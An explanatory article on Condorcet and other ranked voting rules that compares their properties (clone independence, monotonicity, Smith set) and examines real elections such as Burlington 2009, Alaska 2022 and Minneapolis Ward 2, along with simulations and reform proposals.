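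Under Copeland's rule, replacing one candidate with clones can stop another from tying for first. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three tie with one win each. Then replace B with two clones, one of whom beats the other. A now has two wins because it beats both clones. The stronger clone also has two, over the weaker clone and C. C still has one and drops out of the tie, although no voter has changed their mind about C.

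Minimax can even elect the Condorcet loser. Suppose 30 voters choose among three clones, A, B and C, and an outsider, D. Eleven rank the clones A, B, C, nine rank them B, C, A and ten rank them C, A, B. Sixteen voters put D below all three clones, and the other fourteen put D above them. A beats B by 12 votes, B beats C by 10, C beats A by 8, and each clone beats D by 2. Minimax elects D because its worst loss is the smallest, although any one of the clones would have beaten D if the other two had not run.

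Kemeny-Young fails as well. Take 20 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C |
| 7 | B, C, A |
| 6 | C, A, B |
| 1 | B, A, C |

A beats B by 4, B beats C by 8 and C beats A by 6. The ranking B, C, A overrides the smallest total margin, the 4 by which A beats B, so B wins. If a clone of B joins the race, ranking both of them above A overrides two margins of 4, for a total of 8, while ranking C below A overrides only 6. A now wins, so B's party has lost the election by nominating a second candidate.

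The Schulze method is independent of clones. An outsider has the same margin against every clone, so a path through several clones can be shortened to pass through just one without becoming weaker. Adding clones therefore cannot change how strongly outsiders are connected to the group or to each other. Ranked pairs is also independent of clones, but only if it handles equal margins carefully, since clones always produce them. Zavist and Tideman pick one voter and use that voter's ballot to decide which of the equal results comes first.

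This gives one voter more influence than the rest. The alternative is to try every possible order of the equal margins, but Malanowski (2024) points out in *Conquering the Multiverse* that this version is NP-hard to compute. It also fails clone independence. A compromise that Berker and colleagues discuss uses each voter's ballot in turn and declares a tie among all candidates who win at least once. It treats all voters alike, is quick to compute and keeps clone independence.

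Clone independence doesn't restrict which clone wins. Berker and colleagues examine a stricter test, composition consistency. A rule passes if counting all the candidates together gives the same winner as first choosing among the groups of clones, with each group treated as a single candidate, and then choosing among the winning group's members. Schulze fails. In an example with 15 voters, B and C are clones and B beats C by 8 to 7, but Schulze declares them tied because each has a path of strength 3 to the other through the two outsiders, which outweighs B's one-vote lead. IRV fails more severely. In an example with 12 voters, it elects one clone although nine voters prefer the other. Ranked pairs passes when one chosen voter's ballot breaks the ties, but not under the compromise.

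Real voters seldom agree this closely, and the guarantee no longer holds once they disagree even slightly. Delemazure considers near-clones, which are candidates that all but a small share of voters rank side by side. However small that share is, with four or more candidates there are elections under each of ranked pairs, Schulze and IRV in which removing a near-clone changes the result.

### What a lottery can do

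No rule that picks winners without chance can satisfy both composition consistency and a mild form of reinforcement, which requires only that a winner shared by two groups be among the winners overall. Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved in 2016 that a probabilistic rule can satisfy both, and that maximal lotteries are the only such rule under some background conditions.

Maximal lotteries satisfy reinforcement because the margins of two groups add up. If a lottery does not lose on average to any candidate in either group, it does not lose on average in the combined group either. In the nine-voter proof, the first group gives each candidate a one-third chance and the second makes A certain. The groups share no lottery, so reinforcement does not prevent the rule from electing B. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a related 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries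 are the only probabilistic rule to meet a version of Arrow's conditions.

Chance is harder to accept in one presidential election than in hundreds of small decisions, over which luck can even out. A recount also cannot confirm that the draw was fair. A less obvious problem is that ranking a candidate higher can reduce that candidate's chance of winning. With the 20 voters above, A has an 8 in 18 chance, or 44%. If the voter who ranks them B, A, C moves A to the top, A's lead over B grows from 4 to 6, and A's chance falls to 8 in 20, or 40%. C's chance depends on A's lead over B, so weakening B mainly helps C, who loses to B.

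Turning out to vote can have the same effect. If a new voter who ranks A, C, B joins the original 20, A's chance falls from 44% to 41%. But B's chance also falls, from 33% to 29%, so the newcomer is less likely to get their last choice. Whether they are better off depends on how strongly they feel about each candidate.

### The remaining tests

Moving a winner up on some ballots, with no other change, should not make that candidate lose. This is the usual form of monotonicity. *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules* (Woodall, 1997) distinguishes nine forms and shows that many of them conflict with the Condorcet criterion. IRV fails even the usual form. Suppose six voters rank A, B, C, five rank C, A, B, four rank B, C, A and two rank B, A, C. IRV eliminates C first, and A beats B by 11 to 6. If the last two voters move A to the top, IRV eliminates B first, and C beats A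 by 9 to 8.

Under the five non-random Condorcet rules, raising the winner on some ballots cannot make them lose. Raising a candidate cannot reduce their number of pairwise wins, which matters under Copeland's rule, or increase the size of their defeats, which matters under minimax. Under Kemeny-Young, the scores of rankings with that candidate on top rise at least as much as those of any others. Under ranked pairs and Schulze, a candidate can win despite pairwise defeats if strong enough chains of victories lead from them back to the candidates who beat them. Raising the winner cannot weaken those chains or strengthen the defeats.

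Minimax is the only one of the six rules that can elect someone from outside the Smith set. Every member of that set beats every outsider, so under Copeland's rule each member has more wins than any outsider. Under Schulze and ranked pairs, no chain of wins leads from an outsider to a member. Kemeny-Young never ranks an outsider directly above a member, so all the members come first. A lottery that gave outsiders some chance would lose on average to the same lottery restricted to members. Any rule that chooses from the Smith set also excludes the Condorcet loser, who is never in the set when there is more than one candidate.

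Minimax looks like the weakest of the six rules on these tests, but they don't measure positive involvement, which minimax satisfies and ranked pairs does not. This is a weaker relative of participation under which a new voter who ranks a winner first cannot make that winner lose. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proves that a Condorcet-consistent rule that never elects a Condorcet loser must either violate positive involvement or produce some ties that a single extra voter cannot break in favour of each tied candidate. The result still holds if any fixed number of extra voters is allowed, or if clone independence replaces the Condorcet-loser condition. Changing minimax so that it never elects a Condorcet loser, such as D in the 30-voter example, would therefore make it violate positive involvement or produce such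 ties.

The table includes IRV for comparison.

| Rule | Monotonic | Independent of clones | Excludes Condorcet loser | Elects from Smith set | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Minimax | Yes | No | No | No | Low |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes, with Zavist and Tideman's tie-break | Yes | Yes | Low with that tie-break, NP-hard if every order of equal margins counts |
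| Schulze | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Kemeny-Young | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | NP-hard |
| Maximal lotteries | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
| IRV | No | Yes | Yes | No | Low |

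## What ballots, simulations and reform campaigns show

The six rules can disagree only when nobody beats every rival, and on real ballots that is rare. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots:

| Ballots | Elections | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public elections | 538 | 536 (99.6%) |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) |
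| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 328 (100%) |
| Small online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) |

The online polls that had a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and only 33 voters. With so few voters, two options often tie head-to-head, and one tie can be enough to leave a poll without a Condorcet winner. The quarter of polls without a winner in the last row may therefore include some that had ties rather than cycles.

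Elections in which a candidate wins a majority of first choices slightly inflate the share of public elections with a Condorcet winner, because that candidate is automatically the Condorcet winner. Foley and Maskin cite a count of 185 American elections between 2002 and 2022 in which nobody had a first-choice majority, and 183 of them had a Condorcet winner.

The Australian figure may be off by one election. Todd and Volić got their data from the law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos, but Foley and Maskin, citing his paper, report one exception, a mayoral race, among 155 elections in New South Wales. In his abstract on the Election Law Blog, he writes that a Condorcet winner "almost always exists", which fits either version.

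Surveys provide evidence that doesn't depend on how people vote. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used 253 post-election surveys from 59 countries, in which respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election. It disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also redrew each sample 10,000 times, and in 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections no redrawn sample produced a cycle. However, they cite a study of 196 parliamentary elections in which one party seldom beat all the others, though there was always at least one that no other party beat.

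### When instant runoff misses

Todd and Volić name two American elections in which IRV failed to elect a Condorcet winner. The earlier was the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune and McCune, 2021) gives the counts after the two weakest candidates were eliminated. Kurt Wright had 3,297 votes, Bob Kiss 2,982 and Andy Montroll 2,554, so IRV eliminated Montroll, and Kiss beat Wright. But head to head, Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. Burlington's voters later repealed IRV.

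The other was Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, between the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and the more moderate Nick Begich. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, list the ballots:

| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
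| Begich | – | 27,165 | 15,488 | 11,181 | 53,834 |
| Palin | 34,155 | – | 3,678 | 21,177 | 59,010 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,699 | – | 23,650 | 75,756 |

Begich beats Palin head to head by 101,241 to 63,709 and Peltola by 87,989 to 79,434. IRV eliminated him first because he had the fewest first choices, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,244 to 86,175. If 2,589 of the Palin voters who ranked Begich second had put him first, IRV would have eliminated Palin and elected Begich.

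IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two of the 183 contested elections that had one, a rate of about 1%. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* also finds that IRV and Condorcet rules choose the same winner in the overwhelming majority of the roughly 4,000 elections it covers.

### The Minneapolis cycle

The two American elections without a Condorcet winner were for a school board seat in Oakland in 2022 and for the Ward 2 seat on Minneapolis city council in 2021. In Minneapolis, three candidates each beat the two weaker ones but formed a cycle among themselves. McCune and McCune give these results:

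| Winner | Loser | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yusra Arab | Cam Gordon | 4,324 to 4,098 | 226 |
| Cam Gordon | Robin Worlobah | 3,708 to 3,635 | 73 |
| Robin Worlobah | Yusra Arab | 4,056 to 4,037 | 19 |

IRV eliminated Gordon and elected Worlobah. Arab asked for a recount, and the City of Minneapolis' *2021 City Council Ward 2 election results* put the final margin at 13 votes. A few more votes for Arab would have made Arab the Condorcet winner, and there would have been no cycle. (Todd and Volić give slightly different margins of 225, 73 and 15.)

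On any of these figures Arab has the smallest loss, so minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny-Young should all elect Arab. Electowiki's *2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 city council election* also names Arab as the winner under minimax. Yet Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the winner under minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze. That result fits if wins are measured by the number of votes on the winning side, as Debian does, but not if they are measured by Todd and Volić's own margins. Gordon's win over Worlobah is the weakest of the three by number of votes, because only 3,708 voters ranked Gordon above Worlobah. Gordon's total was low partly because 1,572 ballots ranked Arab but neither Gordon nor Worlobah. Minneapolis let people rank at most three of the five candidates, so some of those voters may have had no rankings left for Gordon or Worlobah.

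The winner here depends on whether the voting rule uses margins or winning votes. A maximal lottery based on margins would give Worlobah a 71% chance of winning, Arab 23% and Gordon 6%. Worlobah does well because only Gordon beats Worlobah, and Gordon loses heavily to Arab.

### Burying a rival

Ballots cast under IRV can't show how people would vote under a Condorcet rule. The main worry is burying, which means insincerely ranking a strong rival low to defeat them. Foley and Maskin illustrate it with rounded percentages from the Alaska election. Begich beats Palin by 20 points and Peltola by 3, and Peltola beats Palin by 4. Suppose 12% of all voters, whose sincere ranking is Peltola, Begich, Palin, move Begich to the bottom. Palin now beats Begich by 4 points, which creates a cycle. Peltola has the smallest loss, so minimax elects her instead of Begich.

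It doesn't work on the full ballot counts. The rounded figures give Peltola 41% of first choices when she had 40.2%, and that is enough to change the result:

| After 12% of voters bury Begich | Rounded percentages | Full counts |
|---|---|---|
| Palin beats Begich by | 4 points | 7,732 votes |
| Begich beats Peltola by | 3 points | 8,555 votes |
| Peltola beats Palin by | 4 points | 5,069 votes |
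| Smallest loss | Peltola | Palin |

Peltola's supporters would have elected Palin, their last choice, if they had buried Begich. They could not have elected Peltola under minimax however many of them did this, because she lost to Begich by more than Palin lost to her. To know that beforehand, they would have needed polls accurate to within about a percentage point. Burying is therefore risky, although voters who don't realise this may still try it.

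Foley and Maskin propose a remedy that Maskin developed with Robinette. A candidate's diversity score is the number of different rankings that put the candidate first, counting only rankings that at least 5% of voters submit. If there is no Condorcet winner, the candidate with the lowest score drops out, and first choices break ties. The idea is that a centrist's supporters will split over their second choice, while few supporters of one extreme will rank the other extreme second.

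After the burying, Begich and Peltola each score 3. Palin scores 2, because only 2% of voters rank her first and Peltola second. Palin drops out and Begich beats Peltola 46 to 43, so the voters who did the burying gain nothing.

The remedy depends heavily on the 5% cutoff, which Foley and Maskin chose to fit data from Alaska and Maine. One of Begich's three rankings, the ballot that lists only him, came from just 6% of voters. With a 7% cutoff, Begich and Palin would tie with two rankings each, Begich would drop out for having fewer first choices, and Peltola would win. The method also assumes that most voters see the candidates along roughly the same line. Foley and Maskin report that this held well enough in all 100 state and federal elections they cite from Maine and Alaska, but it might not hold in a city council race with no clear left and right.

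### Would the winners be more moderate?

Many American supporters of Condorcet voting hope it will reduce polarisation. Nate Atkinson, Edward Foley and Scott Ganz tested this in 2024 with simulated elections. As Foley explained on the Election Law Blog, they compared Alaska's system, in which four finalists face an IRV count, with a version that uses a Condorcet rule instead.

*Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that places 100,000 voters per state on a line from −0.5 to 0.5, according to how strongly survey respondents identified with a party. Four random voters become the candidates, and everyone ranks all four by distance. In most states, the Condorcet winners were much closer to the median voter than the IRV winners.

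Part of that result follows from the model's assumptions. When everyone ranks every candidate by distance along one line, the Condorcet winner is always the candidate closest to the median voter, as Black's theorem implies. No rule can elect a closer candidate, so the simulation measures how far IRV falls short.

McCune and colleagues reran the exercise with voters placed by their self-described ideology and with less perfect behaviour. In one version, voters left distant candidates unranked. The researchers set the cutoff so that about a third of voters would rank only one candidate, as in real American elections. A further version added voters who stay at home when no candidate is close to them, and voters who misjudge where candidates stand. With four candidates and a polarised electorate, the winner's average distance from the median voter was:

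| Voter behaviour | Condorcet | IRV | IRV winner further away by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranks everyone | 0.101 | 0.142 | 40.6% |
| Distant candidates left unranked | 0.144 | 0.148 | 2.8% |
| The same, with abstention and misjudged positions | 0.173 | 0.183 | 5.8% |

The gap closes in the second row because the Condorcet winners become more extreme, while the IRV winners hardly change. A voter on the far left who ranks only left-wing candidates no longer helps the centrist beat the right-winger. In the last version, the Borda count or Bucklin voting produced the most moderate winners in every state but Vermont, where IRV did. (Bucklin adds second choices to first choices, then third choices, until someone has a majority.)

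"The difference largely disappears" is a fair summary of the four-candidate results, but with three candidates it does not hold in every state. In Michigan, the IRV winner was 16% further from the median voter with perfect behaviour and 19% further in the most realistic version. In California, the gap fell from 15% to about 3%.

Voters may also not leave as many candidates unranked under a Condorcet rule. McCune and colleagues doubt that they would rank more, since many already cast short ballots under IRV without gaining anything by it. Alaska's 2026 election for governor provides some evidence that voters adjust their rankings to circumstances. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang 2026) reports that more than 67% of those who ranked a Republican first also gave a second choice, after Republican candidates had urged them to, compared with only 25% of those who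 ranked the leading Democrat first. An IRV count never uses the second choices of a front-runner's supporters, but a Condorcet count would. Campaigns might therefore ask supporters to rank more candidates, or fewer if a centrist looked likely to win. In 2022, Palin told her supporters to rank only her, and 36% did.

Neither simulation lets candidates decide whether to run. Foley and Maskin think a Condorcet rule would matter most by changing that decision, because centrists such as Rob Portman, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema stayed out of races they expected to lose. In one set of McCune and colleagues' Michigan simulations, IRV and the Condorcet rule chose different winners about 35% of the time, compared with roughly 1% in contested American elections. The simulations' random candidates may exaggerate the difference, or the present system may keep out the candidates who would make the two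 rules disagree. Existing ballots can't show which explanation is right, because they list only the people who ran.

### Proposals for reform

Foley and Maskin want candidates of all parties to compete together in an open primary that sends three finalists to a Condorcet general election. With three finalists, there are only three head-to-head totals, which officials could publish on election night as the votes come in. Foley also advocates a version with three to five finalists, under the name "consensus choice".

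In *How Consensus Choice Voting Could Strengthen U.S. Democracy* (Social Impact Review), Foley argues that 25 Republican senators first won their seats after defeating a primary opponent whom most general-election voters would have preferred. No ranked ballots exist for those contests, so the figure depends on Foley's judgement of what voters would have done. The argument is also more against party primaries than against IRV. Alaska's open primary already lets a moderate reach the general election, although Begich's defeat shows that this may not be enough for a moderate to win.

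With more than three finalists, a rule for cycles has to be simple enough to explain to voters. Holliday proposes electing the candidate with the most head-to-head wins and, if several tie, the one with the smallest loss. In the earlier 54-voter example, this breaks Copeland's tie between A and B in B's favour. With four finalists and no tied pairs, each leading candidate has at most one loss, so it is clear which loss to compare. With five, each may have two losses, and Holliday then compares their smallest ones.

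Holliday proves that this is the only rule for four finalists that meets a particular set of principles, leaving aside ties and equal margins. One is that only the margins should matter. For ballots that rank some or all of the candidates, this amounts to three requirements:

- If a voter swaps two neighbouring candidates, the effect on the result is the same whichever voter does it.
- If two voters who left the same candidates unranked now rank them in opposite orders, the result doesn't change.
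- Adding two complete ballots that are exact opposites doesn't change the result either.

Another principle favours a candidate who is clearly closer to being a Condorcet winner, and others settle the cases where closeness alone doesn't decide.

The rule is simple, but it shares Copeland's problem with clones. In a three-way cycle, the candidate with the smallest loss wins. But if the party of the one rival who beats that candidate also nominates a clone, the original winner no longer has enough wins to tie for the lead. An open primary with four finalists could easily produce such a pair from the same party.

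Robert Bristow Johnson (2023) proposes a smaller change to IRV, called bottom-two runoff, and provides draft legal wording. The Vermont legislature's website includes the paper among its documents on H.424, a 2023 bill. In each round, the two candidates with the fewest votes are compared head-to-head, and the loser drops out. A Condorcet winner never loses such a contest. In Alaska, Begich would have beaten Palin and then Peltola. But burying is more dangerous here than under minimax. If 18,767 of the voters who ranked Peltola first and Begich second had moved Begich to the bottom, he would have lost to Palin in the first round, and Peltola would have won.

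McCune and colleagues warn that the public might resist a winner with few first choices. In a three-candidate race, the Condorcet winner has the fewest first choices whenever IRV elects someone else. They also cite an objection by Michael Parsons and Rachel Hutchinson that a Condorcet rule may not elect the true Condorcet winner if voters depart from ideal behaviour. Hutchinson works at FairVote, which campaigns for IRV, but the Alaska ballots support the objection. If about 8,600 more of Palin's supporters had ranked only her, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner according to the ballots, even though no voter had changed their mind about Peltola or Begich.

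Experience with real elections can't yet settle these objections. Foley and Maskin write that political elections have rarely used Condorcet voting, and Fox and Bruyns know of none that has used Copeland, ranked pairs or Schulze. McCune and colleagues would like to see a jurisdiction try a Condorcet rule.

In November 2026, Alaskans voted 54% to 46% to keep their election system, which includes IRV, according to Huang, who writes for FairVote. It was the third statewide vote on the system and the widest margin in its favour. Voters were not offered a Condorcet count, and because the measure covered the open primary and a rule on disclosing political donations as well as IRV, they may have had any of the three in mind.
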